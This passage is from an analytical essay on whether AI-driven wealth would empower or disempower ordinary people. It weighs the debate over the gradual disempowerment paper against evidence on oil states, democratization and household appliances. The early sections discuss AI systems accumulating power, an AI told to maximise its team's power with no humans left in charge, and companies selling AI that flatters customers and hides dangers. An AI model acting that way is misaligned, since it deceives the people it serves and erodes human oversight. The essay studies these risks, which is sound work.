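These figures assume that the prices of what people buy stay level. That is doubtful for land, because its supply is nearly fixed. If land prices rose in step with the economy, people in the bottom row could buy about a twentieth of the land they could at the start. For anything scarce that AI-run businesses also wanted, people's relative loss of income would become an absolute loss in what they could buy.

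The outcome depends first on whether anything besides people can own wealth and keep it. Davidson sees no competitive pressure toward AI systems owning capital, because an owner can let an AI make money without oversight and still collect the proceeds. His critics in the thread answered that an AI-run organization could avoid tax, much as companies do, by making its own consumption hard to distinguish from its business costs. They also thought his argument about wages would wrongly imply that competition leaves companies with nothing to invest, since some companies earn more than they spend and build lasting advantages.

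An owner's share of capital also depends on how much they reinvest. Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them to invest it and spend only the interest. People would then have an income that didn't rely on the government redistributing money every year. But if they spent all the interest, their capital would stay the same size while other owners reinvested and the economy grew. At 20% growth a year, their share would fall to about a fortieth of what it was in 20 years. To protect people's share as well as their income, the government would have to require them to reinvest most of the interest.

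Even if humans together keep 100% of the wealth, most of them may not keep much. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the argument that everyone will earn the same return because their AI investment advisers will be about equally good. The distribution of wealth would then stay roughly as it was when AI took over the work, possibly after a burst of inequality just before that point.

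In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell cites fellow economist Thomas Piketty's finding that America's largest university endowments earned outsized returns from 1980 to 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. The rich also tend to save more of their income. AI advice might remove the gap in expertise, but it wouldn't enable a poor family to save as much as a rich one. If half the world's capital grew 20% a year and the other half 15%, the slower half would make up only 30% of the total after 20 years, though humans would still own all of it.

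### Aristocrats who did well out of decline

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum used the aristocracy to make the opposite point. Aristocrats lost power as a class during the Industrial Revolution, the commenter argued, but the world isn't zero-sum, so individual aristocrats didn't have to become worse off, and most other people gained. Humans could similarly live on land, businesses and investments, as retirees do, while AI systems ran more of the world. AI systems might also have interests that deserve moral weight.

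A commenter on Beren's essay develops the same view. The commenter notes that some aristocrats became industrialists and profited greatly, and compares handing power to AI with letting children grow up and pursue their own goals.

Others in that thread disagreed about what happened to the aristocrats. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another asked about the French royals and the Qing dynasty, and listed conquest, land reform and communism among the usual outcomes. Families who kept their estates are easier to find today than families who lost everything, so the survivors may make aristocrats seem to have fared better than they did.

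The comparison does show that a group can lose influence and still grow richer. It is morally attractive mainly because power passed to ordinary people, who had as good a claim to it as aristocrats did. It is far less clear that an AI system has such a claim. If it doesn't, power would pass to something that gains nothing from having it. In any case, the comparison is an argument that disempowerment might be acceptable, and it doesn't support the claim that abundance will prevent it.

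### Who would be left with power

Davidson mainly objects that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI (AI that doesn't pursue what the people it serves want) or end with a few humans holding power. He asks how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies could all lose power if their AI systems did what they wanted. Truthful assistants would warn them. Only a few dozen people would have to agree to stop, and each would have a reason to keep the agreement because they would deal with one another repeatedly.

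Kulveit doubts that presidents and chief executives direct their institutions even now, because they often serve the organization as much as they run it. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution too. If government AI served the state, human officials would approve its decisions but have no real power over them. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

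Another co-author thinks leaders might give up power knowingly. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Each such bargain would put pressure on other leaders, since they need power now to have any later.

In another thread, a defender of the paper made a similar point by imagining two rival teams of humans and AI. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other gives the same instruction but adds that humans must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, he expects the first team to win, with no humans in charge of it. His opponent asked why only one team should survive, and thought that handing over decisions was fine so long as people still got to spend the profits. The defender's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the winner takes everything.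 If the weaker team can survive with a somewhat smaller share, its humans may be able to stay in charge.

In the thread under Davidson's post, someone also asked why truthful assistants would make much difference when political leaders today regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers. Davidson conceded part of this, but thought it less plausible that AI advisers would fail to give enough warning of everyone's death than of a future much worse than people could have had.

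On culture, Davidson argues that AI may supply most of what people watch and read, but people with money will decide what to buy. Those who get hooked on harmful material will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who flourish. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want in the first place. His example is anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, which he says influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. Davidson answers that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture. But the owner of a clickbait company wants clicks, whatever he thinks of the articles, so human ownership doesn't guarantee much about what those systems will produce.

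Another commenter offered a better reason for hope. If AI makes entertainment very cheap to make, groups with 1% of the resources might produce material almost as gripping as everyone else's, and audiences might prefer material that supported their interests. So far, both sides of the debate have supported their claims about culture with anecdotes.

Davidson would also welcome some of what the paper warns against. He describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and compares letting them make big decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them. He thinks well-aligned AI might carry out people's wishes better than they could themselves, so people could gain more effective control over what happens by making fewer decisions.

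Ordinary delegation partly supports him. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gets more of what she wants than if she operated on herself. But she can choose another surgeon, ask for a second opinion and sue. Handing decisions to AI would add to people's power in the same way if they could take those decisions back, but competition could put anyone who did so at a serious disadvantage.

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and that resolves conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. He thinks such AI could still lead to disempowerment. If "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity would want on reflection, he agrees that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need misalignment. Davidson understood the distinction and still disagreed. Even with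 AI aligned only in the first sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

Davidson does accept that most people could lose power once governments no longer need their labour, a problem some writers call the intelligence curse. Power could then gather among a small number of capital owners, executives and officials without anyone plotting to seize it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He offers no model for the figure and calls his notes "very rough".

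Davidson also tried to make the best case for the scenario he doubts. In it, customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop selling AI that is frank about the dangers because it makes them look bad. The companies then start to believe their own products, until nobody has an adviser who will tell them what is going wrong. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought companies would have good reasons to keep truthful models for their own use.

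Even if Davidson's main objection is entirely right, it mostly corrects the paper on who would hold power in place of most people. It gives little support to the expectation that abundance will spread power widely. Most people would have a tiny share of influence whether a few humans or none ended up in charge, so the difference may matter less to them than the debate suggests. It could still affect how they respond, because a small elite can quarrel or change its mind.

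### Whether to wait

Davidson would leave most of the work on gradual disempowerment for later. An AI takeover or a coup might be impossible to reverse by the time anyone saw it coming, but people could study a gradual problem as it develops, with help from much better AI. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. If it were good enough to help fix the problem, companies could set millions of copies to work on it at over 100 times human speed. An AI misaligned enough to sabotage that work would pose the more familiar danger of AI seeking power.

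Mowshowitz partly agrees. He thinks asking an aligned and very capable AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment could work, though he wouldn't want this to be the main plan. He worries that people may already have taken steps they can't undo, such as making very powerful models available to everyone.

The argument for waiting also assumes that society can correct itself. Davidson asks why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't help one another keep people powerful, since people start with influence over all three. A co-author replied that the same links could also take power away from people, especially if the idea of handing power to AI as fast as possible caught on. Neither has shown which tendency is stronger.

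Waiting is also risky because prosperity can hide the early losses. In the table's 15% case, people are four times richer after ten years, but their share of spending has already fallen to 65%. They could still do a great deal about it then, but they would have to be tracking their share, because they couldn't see the decline in their incomes.

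## Rising incomes, oil wealth and political freedom

If abundance gives ordinary people influence over their governments, countries should become more democratic as they grow richer. Comparisons between rich and poor countries seem to support this. The political scientist Carles Boix reports in *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011) that 94% of countries with incomes above $10,000 a head held free and competitive elections in 1999, compared with 18% of those below $2,000. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset made the connection famous in 1959, arguing that wealth, industry, cities and education develop together and bring democracy with them. Political scientists call this view modernization theory.

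Christian Welzel, another political scientist, sets out the steps in *Freedom Rising* (2013), using worldwide surveys of people's values. First, people gain money, education and ways of contacting one another. Freedom then becomes more useful to them, since a right to publish is of little use to someone who can't read. They come to care more about choosing for themselves, equality between the sexes and having a say in public decisions. Once enough people hold these values, they press for rights, and rulers find it hard to refuse. Welzel thinks that rights granted before this point tend to exist in law but not in practice.

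Welzel's sequence is close to the optimists' chain from resources to influence, with a change in values in the middle. It doesn't obviously require the government to need people's work. If Welzel is right, wealth from AI could start the sequence just as wealth from factories did.

### Comparing a country with its own past

But other factors may make a country both rich and democratic. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but it also differs in colonial history, legal tradition and geography. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues therefore asked in *Income and Democracy* (2008) whether Colombia becomes more democratic as it gets richer.

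Their method uses country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline to account for everything about it that stays the same during the period. A similar adjustment for each year accounts for worldwide waves of democratization. The test is then whether countries score higher than usual after being richer than usual.

Suppose a rich country scores 0.9 for democracy and a poor one scores 0.4. Over forty years both triple their incomes, and neither score changes. Someone comparing the two countries would conclude that richer countries are more democratic, but would find no effect of income when comparing each country with its own past.

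In simplified form, the equation is:

democracy now = α × (democracy five years ago) + γ × (log of income five years ago) + country baseline + year effect + error

The dispute is about γ, the effect of income. Acemoglu and colleagues used political rights scores from Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' freedom, for 150 countries between 1960 and 2000. With the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, they estimated γ at 0.072 without the country baselines and 0.010 with them. On the first estimate, doubling a country's income would eventually raise its score by about 0.17, a third of the gap between the United States and Colombia at the time. On the second, it would raise the score by about 0.01.

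The second estimate is too imprecise to rule out the first on its own, since two standard errors above it is 0.080. The case against income depends more on Acemoglu and colleagues' repeated failure to find the effect using other methods. For example, they used changes in income that should have had no direct effect on politics, such as those caused by growth in a country's trading partners. They also compared 37 countries in 1900 and 2000. Neither test showed that income promotes democracy.

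Over 500 years, however, the countries that grew most tended to become more democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that at a few critical moments, such as European colonization, countries set off on different paths, some toward both prosperity and democracy and others toward neither. Among former colonies, the 500-year link disappears once the researchers control for population density in 1500, the date of independence and how far early institutions limited rulers. On this account, wealth and political freedom have common causes, and more wealth wouldn't by itself bring more freedom.

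### What a longer record shows

Boix replied with data on all sovereign countries from the early nineteenth century to the end of the twentieth. He also used country and year effects, and found that higher income made dictatorships more likely to become democracies and democracies more likely to survive. The effect was weaker after 1945, which would help explain why studies of recent decades often do not find it.

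His most persuasive evidence is that countries that were rich in 1850 were usually still rich in 2000, while democracy in 1850 was a poor guide to democracy in 2000. The correlation between the two dates was 0.78 for income and only 0.17 for democracy. Income accounted for about 1% of the differences in democracy between countries in 1850, but 47% in 1930. If old institutions had directly produced both wealth and democracy, the rich countries of 1850 should already have been more democratic than the rest. Instead, they grew rich before they became more democratic. Old institutions might still have affected politics after a long delay, but perhaps partly by making countries richer.

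The decades after 1960 were also a poor time to look for the effect. Of 53 countries that were democratic in 1960, 45 were still democratic thirty years later, and 54 of the other 70 were still undemocratic, which left few changes for a method that depends on them. Growth can't raise the democracy score of a country that is already fully democratic, and during the Cold War the two superpowers supported friendly governments whatever their citizens wanted. The political scientist Daniel Treisman adds that dictators who only want to stay in power often prepare their countries for a rapid move to democracy after they have gone. Twenty years of growth under one ruler could therefore seem to have no political effect until he died.

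Other researchers dispute the 2008 result on technical grounds. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method was bound to produce insignificant effects, and that a small change to it reveals a strong effect. In *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, Cervellati, Jung and colleagues (2012) found that the effect differs between former colonies and other countries, so an average near zero may hide real effects in both groups.

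The optimists can fairly claim that rising incomes have probably helped democracy over long periods, though slowly and not everywhere. The reason matters for AI. In Boix's theory, the rich accept democracy when the taxes that poorer voters would impose cost them less than repressing those voters. Development made democracy more acceptable to the rich because inequality fell over the long run, wealth moved from land into capital that owners could take abroad, and a given tax bill hurt less as incomes rose.

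AI could make the rich so wealthy that they would hardly notice the tax. But if it also concentrated wealth or made repression easier, Boix's reasoning would predict less democracy even as average incomes rose.

### Governments that don't need taxpayers

Oil helps separate the effects of wealth from the effects of the work that usually produces it. A rentier state lives largely on payments for a resource, mostly from foreigners, while only a few of its people help produce it. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes how this could keep a government undemocratic.

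First, the government sells oil and taxes its people lightly or not at all. In early modern England and France, monarchs who wanted more tax faced demands for representation in return. A ruler with oil has less need for that bargain, and people who pay no tax may be less inclined to ask where the money goes. Next, the government spends some of the oil money on public jobs, subsidies and services, which eases discontent. It can spend the rest on police and soldiers in case the discontent returns.

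Oil may also interrupt the sequence that Lipset and Welzel describe. An oilfield employs few people, so a country can become rich without most of its people getting the education and specialized jobs that helped people elsewhere to organize.

Ross tested these ideas using data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that relied on oil exports were markedly more authoritarian, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exporters of other minerals showed a similar pattern, but exporters of farm goods did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income usually goes to private growers before it reaches the state. Ross found at least some support for each proposed cause.

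The merchants of Kuwait are an unusually clear example of people exchanging power for wealth. Before oil, the ruling family depended on them for money and had to listen to them. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants, who largely gave up their claim to a part in government in return for a generous share of the new wealth. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, except that the merchants knew what they were giving up.

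The link between taxes and representation has critics too. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes provoked revolts, but the revolts didn't turn into pressure for democracy.

### Whether oil is to blame

Ross's study compared countries with one another, so it was open to the same objection as the early work on income, that oil states may have been undemocratic for other reasons. Causation could also run the other way. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, cites research suggesting that conflict and poor institutions make countries depend on their natural resources. If war closes a country's factories, oil will make up a larger share of its exports even if the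 country pumps no more of it.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used records going back to 1800 to compare countries with their own past. Of the 53 countries they studied that relied on oil or minerals, 19 tended to become more democratic as resource income rose and less democratic as it fell. Eight showed the opposite pattern, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that relying on oil or minerals does not generally make countries less democratic.

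Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and objected that oil mattered little for most of those two centuries. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person in a year, at 2007 prices, until 1918, and only four did in 1949. In poorer countries, foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalized their oil, mainly in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. If oil protects rulers by making them less dependent on taxes, the effect should appear only once they receive the money.

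Andersen and Ross also thought that Haber and Menaldo had not compared oil states with a control group of other countries. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries did so much faster. The table shows the yearly chance of a transition to democracy.

| Period | Countries with little or no oil | Countries producing over $100 of oil a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
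| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

For countries producing over $500 a person, the chance after 1980 was only 0.74%. The gap opened at about the time the theory predicts. Andersen and Ross concede they can't prove that nationalization was the cause, and the size of the effect depends on when they assume it began. If it began in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income a person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points if it began in 1984.

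They suspect that these figures are too low, because their model lumps dictatorships together with democracies. Other studies suggest that oil helps dictatorships last but has no average effect on democracies. But *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research showing that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it.

Since about 1980, oil money that goes directly to an undemocratic government has helped that government survive. This claim is narrower than the phrase "resource curse" suggests, but more believable. The evidence doesn't show that a windfall usually destroys a working democracy, which is the risk from AI that people in Europe or North America would most want to know about.

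### Norway and the Emirates

Norway and the United Arab Emirates both have a lot of oil and very high living standards. On the United Nations' 2025 Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, Norway scored 0.970 and the Emirates scored 0.940, just above the United States. But in its 2025 report, Freedom House gave Norway 40 points out of 40 for political rights and the Emirates 5. Emiratis can help choose half the members of a federal council, but the council only advises the government, and the rulers of the emirates decide who may vote.

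An Emirati with a secure public job and free healthcare can study abroad, start a business or stay at home with her children. But she can't vote the government out, and she risks prison if she campaigns against it. So oil wealth has given her a good deal of individual agency but very little collective agency.

Emiratis are also only about a tenth of the population. Foreigners do most of the work, and they can't vote and very rarely become citizens. Their case is a problem for the idea that people have power because others need their work. The Emirates would barely function without these workers, but the country can replace almost any one of them, and a worker whose right to stay depends on an employer is in a weak position to make demands. Being needed seems to give people political power only if they can also organize, or refuse to work without facing deportation.

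The Emirates show that people can become rich without gaining political power, but Emiratis had no national vote to lose when the oil money came. Kuwait is a better case for studying such a loss because it had an elected parliament. In May 2024 its emir dissolved that parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, while Kuwaitis remained among the richest people in the world. But Kuwait had also kept an outspoken parliament for most of the previous sixty years, with a few interruptions, while oil paid for nearly everything the state did. If oil money makes parliaments powerless, it took decades to do so in Kuwait.

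Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a set of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies the rentier argument to AI. It quotes a Norwegian economist who emphasizes that the country already had a capable civil service, working courts and a press that watched how the system performed. It also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway saves much of its oil income in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian.

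Norway shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall while it also depends on taxpayers. Drago and Laine put oil's share of Norwegian government revenue at about 30%, so most of the money comes from elsewhere, much of it from people who work. Norway therefore doesn't show that good institutions would be enough in a democracy that hardly needed taxpayers, and no country has yet shown what happens in that case.

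### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think advanced AI could produce such a country. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they argue that governments and companies look after people largely because they need them, and would have less reason to once AI did the work better and more cheaply.

They expect this to be worse than the resource curse. Oil states still need people to run ministries and armies, but AI and robots might do that work too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries and the workers for them, whereas AI is more likely to keep improving.

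People often reply that some jobs will always go to humans because customers will prefer them. Drago and Laine take teaching as an example. Parents may well want a human teacher, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for one. Parents could pay for one themselves only if they still had an income.

They welcome abundance, but they too doubt that people could stay comfortable for long without influence, because human greed and competition between states have no natural stopping point.

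The history of oil partly supports this worry. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed desperately poor.

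Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a serious rebellion. If they are right, even the comfort of Omanis came partly from their power to frighten their government. Drago and Laine add that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that power, and with it the ruler's reason to be generous.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) makes a related argument but presents it as an unlikely extreme. Carvalho also thinks AI could bring a world of plenty with more freedom than ever. In his bad scenario, the rich and powerful have no reason to support public education or a basic income. Output might also shrink as AI replaced people, in which case prosperity wouldn't mask their loss of power. He recommends strong competition policy to keep a few AI companies from gaining too much economic and political power.

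### How far AI resembles oil

The comparison with oil is weakest on who gets the money first. An oil state usually owns its oil, but private companies own most advanced AI. In that respect AI is more like oil before the 1970s, when companies kept much of the profit. Andersen and Ross found no sign that oil prevented democracy in producing countries during that period. A government that taxed AI companies would still depend on taxpayers and have reason to listen to them, but those taxpayers would be companies. If paying taxes brings influence over the government, that influence would move from wage earners to the owners and managers of AI companies.

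How widely AI profits spread would then matter a lot. If millions of small firms earned money with cheap AI, the economy might look more like one based on farm exports, which Ross didn't find harmful to democracy. Drago and Laine make a similar point about weapons. Scarce bronze let a small class of charioteers dominate the battlefield, but iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread with it. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that more people can own and use to earn a living. But farms and iron-age armies also needed many people. Cheap AI could spread profits among many owners and still leave everyone else with nothing to offer that others needed.

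AI could also provide the education that oil wealth tends to leave out. A government with oil wealth doesn't have to educate its people, but AI tutors might teach them very cheaply whether or not the government cared. If Welzel's sequence is right, people with education, income and easy contact with one another would go on demanding rights. This is probably the best reason for thinking that an AI-funded state would be freer than an oil-funded one. But Boix's theory suggests that rulers must also expect to lose less by giving way than by repression, and AI might make repression easier while making people more demanding.

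All of this assumes that AI mostly replaces human work. An economist writing in *Persuasion*, an online magazine, argues that new technology has mostly complemented it. James Watt's steam engine put some mining crews out of work, but it also made deeper mines, larger ironworks and eventually railways possible, which created kinds of work nobody had foreseen. The economist expects AI to do the same, because people will keep noticing things that could be better, however rich they become, and will look for new ways to combine their skills with the machines. For example, if AI handles the paperwork involved in caring for children and the old, care becomes cheaper, and people may want more of it from human carers.

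This argument has a good record, since every earlier prediction that machines would leave people with nothing to do has failed. But wanting new things doesn't guarantee that people will be needed to provide them. A man who thinks of a better kind of kitchen gets a new job from the idea only if he can contribute something to the kitchen that an AI system can't do better or more cheaply. Care is a stronger example, because people may want a human carer for her own sake, but somebody must still be able to pay her.

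The essay also describes how steam-powered mills gave many women their first wages. Western territories in the United States then expanded married women's property rights to attract workers and investment. This is a good example of technology leading to political freedom, but the territories acted partly because they depended on people's work, and Drago and Laine expect AI to end that dependence.

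We should eventually be able to tell which side is right from where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, and Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift toward the revenue sources of oil states. But a government could raise that share just by taxing companies more heavily. A clearer warning would be a long fall in the share of revenue from people's wages and spending, in a country that hadn't cut those taxes. If AI mostly complements human work, that fall shouldn't happen.

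## Household appliances and women's paid work

When Altman and Pachocki compared AI to the electrification of rural America, they wrote mainly about comfort. Many economists think electrical appliances also gave women more power by cutting housework, which freed them to earn their own money. A wife with a wage can leave her husband more easily, and he may listen to her more if she stays.

Housework was once heavy labour. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) reports that only 24% of American houses had running water in 1890, and that the average household carried 9,000 gallons of water and 7 tons of coal a year. The share of married women who worked for pay rose from about 5% in 1900 to about 50% in 1980, and the paper argues that household machines caused much of this rise.

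### From appliances to jobs

"Engines of Liberation" begins with an estimate that the average household spent 58 hours a week on cooking, laundry and cleaning in 1900, and 18 hours in 1975. In the paper's model, a household saves the same amount of time by buying modern appliances. These get cheaper every year, so rich households buy them first and poorer ones follow. The husband always has a 40-hour job and the wife does all the housework. The couple decides whether she should take a 40-hour job too.

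They weigh what her wage would buy against the free time they would lose. With the model's numbers, and leaving out saving, she takes the job if

0.33 × ln(1 + w) > 0.47 × ln(free time without her job / free time with it),

where w is her wage as a fraction of her husband's. The left side is the gain from her job and the right side is the cost. The couple has 224 waking hours a week between them. With the old methods, her job would cut their free time from 126 hours to 86, or by almost a third. With appliances, it would cut their free time from 166 hours to 126, or by about a quarter, so the same job costs them less.

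The table adds the change in women's pay, which rose from 48% of men's in 1900 to 59% in 1980. The last column comes from the full model, in which couples can save and women can work for part of their lives.

| Housework | Women's pay relative to men's | Gain from her job | Cost of her job | Married women working (full model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 48% | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0% |
| Old methods | 59% | 0.153 | 0.180 | 10% |
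| Appliances | 48% | 0.129 | 0.130 | 28% |
| Appliances | 59% | 0.153 | 0.130 | 51% |

Appliances alone account for 28 points of the 51-point rise, and better pay alone for 10. The remaining 13 points appear only when both change, because few women with 58 hours of housework to do would take a job for higher pay. In a second version of the model, where women can work any number of hours, labour-saving goods account for about half of the rise.

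The model shows only that appliances could have had this effect. Greenwood and colleagues chose the weights on goods and free time so that the model would match 1980, so the match doesn't test the model. They also gave each couple a single set of preferences, so the model can't show whether the wife gained any power over her husband. A housewife with more free time but no money of her own would be better off by the model's measure, and she might agree, but she would find it no easier to leave her husband.

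### Whether the machines saved time

The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household machines saved housewives much less time than people suppose. Many of the machines replaced work that husbands, children and servants used to do. Stoves burned less wood than open hearths, so men had less to chop, but women began to cook more elaborate meals. Families with washing machines sent less laundry out and changed their clothes more often. Once families had cars, shops stopped delivering and mothers did the driving.

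A trial in 1945–46 shows how both sides could be right. One farm wife needed about four hours to wash a 38-pound load by hand and four and a half to iron it. Electrical equipment cut the total from eight and a half hours to less than two and a half. But if her family had then used three and a half times as many clean clothes, she would have spent about as long on laundry as before.

In the second version of Greenwood and colleagues' model, cheaper appliances reduce a housewife's housework if machines substitute easily for her time. Otherwise she does more housework, because each hour now achieves more. Greenwood and colleagues assume easy substitution, using a figure from studies of business cycles, and warn that it may not suit changes over a century.

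Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked old time diaries to modern surveys. She estimated that women of prime working age did only about 6 hours a week less housework in 1965 than in 1900. By 2005, women did another 12 hours less, while men did about 13 hours more than in 1900. Her broader definition of housework includes childcare and shopping, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between her 6 hours and the model's 40.

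The timing also fits the model poorly. By 1965 most American homes had a refrigerator and a washing machine, but most of the fall in women's housework came later, as women took jobs, so the jobs may have reduced the housework. Greenwood and colleagues themselves cite 1976 figures showing that working wives did about 20 hours of housework a week and other wives did 34, though the two groups probably owned much the same appliances.

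Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation* argues that American women first took paid work because of wartime demand for labour and the spread of jobs that needed less physical strength, and that their busy households then bought appliances. Households also bought more appliances in counties where domestic help had become scarcer. Appliances may still have helped women keep their jobs, but that is a smaller role than they have in the model.

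### Power lines in KwaZulu-Natal

South Africa's electrification is a more direct test. After apartheid ended, the national electricity company connected two million households in a few years. In *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, Dinkelman (2010) studied 1,816 poor rural communities in the province of KwaZulu-Natal, a fifth of which got an electricity project between 1996 and 2001.

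A simple comparison showed no clear difference in women's employment between communities with and without a project. But the company tended to reach places where jobs were already disappearing, which could have hidden a benefit. Dinkelman therefore compared communities by the slope of their land, because power lines cost more to build on steep ground. A community with land ten degrees steeper was about 8 percentage points less likely to get a project. If slope affects employment only through electricity, comparing flatter and steeper communities in the same district shows electricity's effect on employment.

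By this method, electricity raised women's employment by 9 to 9.5 percentage points, from about 7%. In a typical community of 264 women, that would mean 41 employed instead of 18. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 5 to 35 points. The share of households cooking with wood fell by 27 points, which is consistent with women spending less time on chores, but Dinkelman had no data on their time use. The supply was too weak for factories, though some people may have used it to start small businesses at home.

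Dinkelman also used household surveys to follow larger districts over time. For the average increase in electrification, women's hourly wages fell by about 20% and their total earnings did not clearly change, while men's earnings rose by about 16%. More women seem to have found work, but it is doubtful that women gained the income that would have made it easier to leave.

Bensch, Gotz and Ankel-Peters (2020) repeated Dinkelman's analysis in *Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* and doubted that slope affected jobs only through electricity. For example, people on flat land may also find it easier to travel to work. Dinkelman had anticipated some of this objection. In 373 communities that already had electricity before 1996, she found no link between slope and the growth of women's employment, and her results were similar for communities without main roads. But educated people moved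 toward the flatter communities, and she claims only that newcomers can't explain the whole effect.

Research elsewhere gives some support to the idea that appliances helped bring women into paid work. *Assessing the 'Engines of Liberation'* (2008) found that lower appliance prices led more women to seek work. *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation* (Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez-Cabrera, 2026) found that participation in Peru rose as imported appliances became cheaper, though many other things changed there between 1981 and 2017.

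The benefits don't always reach women who lack a job or much say at home. *Rural electrification, gender and the labor market* (2018) found that electricity in India and South Africa raised the incomes of men and women in paid work, but this is of little direct use to people without paid work. *Access to Electricity and Gendered Labor Allocation*, a study of Ethiopia, reports that women gained paid work in several countries, but that some households prioritized the husband's working time.

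### A reason to stay at school

Electricity also changed the paid work available to women outside the home. Vidart (2024), in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity*, argues that it raised the pay for skilled jobs that needed little physical strength, which gave girls more reason to study and educated women more reason to work. In her model of successive generations, fitted to American data from 1880 to 1940, this process explains a quarter of the rise in women's labour force participation. The model also reproduces the slow fall in housework that Ramey found, which counts in its favour. Vidart also supports the theory with newly digitized records of early electrification.

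*Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation* (2020) uses differences in hydroelectric potential to separate the effect of power lines from other local trends. It finds that between 1910 and 1940, electrification raised the share of operatives, mostly machine workers, by 3.5 percentage points in the average American county and cut the share of farmers by 2.9 points.

Much of the benefit may have gone to daughters. When new power plants brought electricity to more American homes in the middle of the century, women's employment did not rise immediately. But teenage girls attended school more, and girls who grew up in homes with electricity were more likely to work as adults. Someone checking after five years would have found that life was more convenient but that women were no more independent.

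Wages also affected what women did with the time that appliances saved. In *Revisiting the Link Between Electrification and Fertility* (2024), Vidart separates two effects of electricity on family size before 1940. Appliances reduced the work of raising children, while higher wages for women meant that mothers gave up more income by staying at home with them. Without the higher wages, some families might have used the saved time to raise another child.

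### Permission to work and to leave

A washing machine could not help a married woman become a teacher if the local school board refused to hire married women. Claudia Goldin reports in *Understanding the Gender Gap* (1990) that 87% of American school districts had this rule in 1942. Most of these rules disappeared over the next decade or so. In Switzerland, one of the richest countries in the world, women could not vote in national elections until 1971, and a wife needed her husband's consent to take a job until 1988, even though many Swiss women had well-equipped kitchens by then.

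Contraception made it less risky for women to invest years in training. In *The Power of the Pill* (2002), Goldin and her fellow economist Lawrence Katz found that when American states gave young unmarried women access to the pill around 1970, more of them trained for professions such as law and medicine, and they married later.

Divorce law affected how much bargaining power a wage gave a wife. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that domestic violence fell by roughly 30% and suicide among women by 8 to 16% in American states that began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's agreement. Many of the women who benefited probably stayed married, since a husband whose wife could leave had more reason to treat her well. This is good evidence that being able to leave gives people power even when they stay.

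Nobody has divided the credit among all these causes. Greenwood and colleagues' 28 points and Vidart's quarter can't be added, because they come from different models and cover different years. The causes also depended on one another. A law degree was worth little to a woman no firm would hire, and the right to divorce was hard to use without an income.

### Somewhere for the time to go

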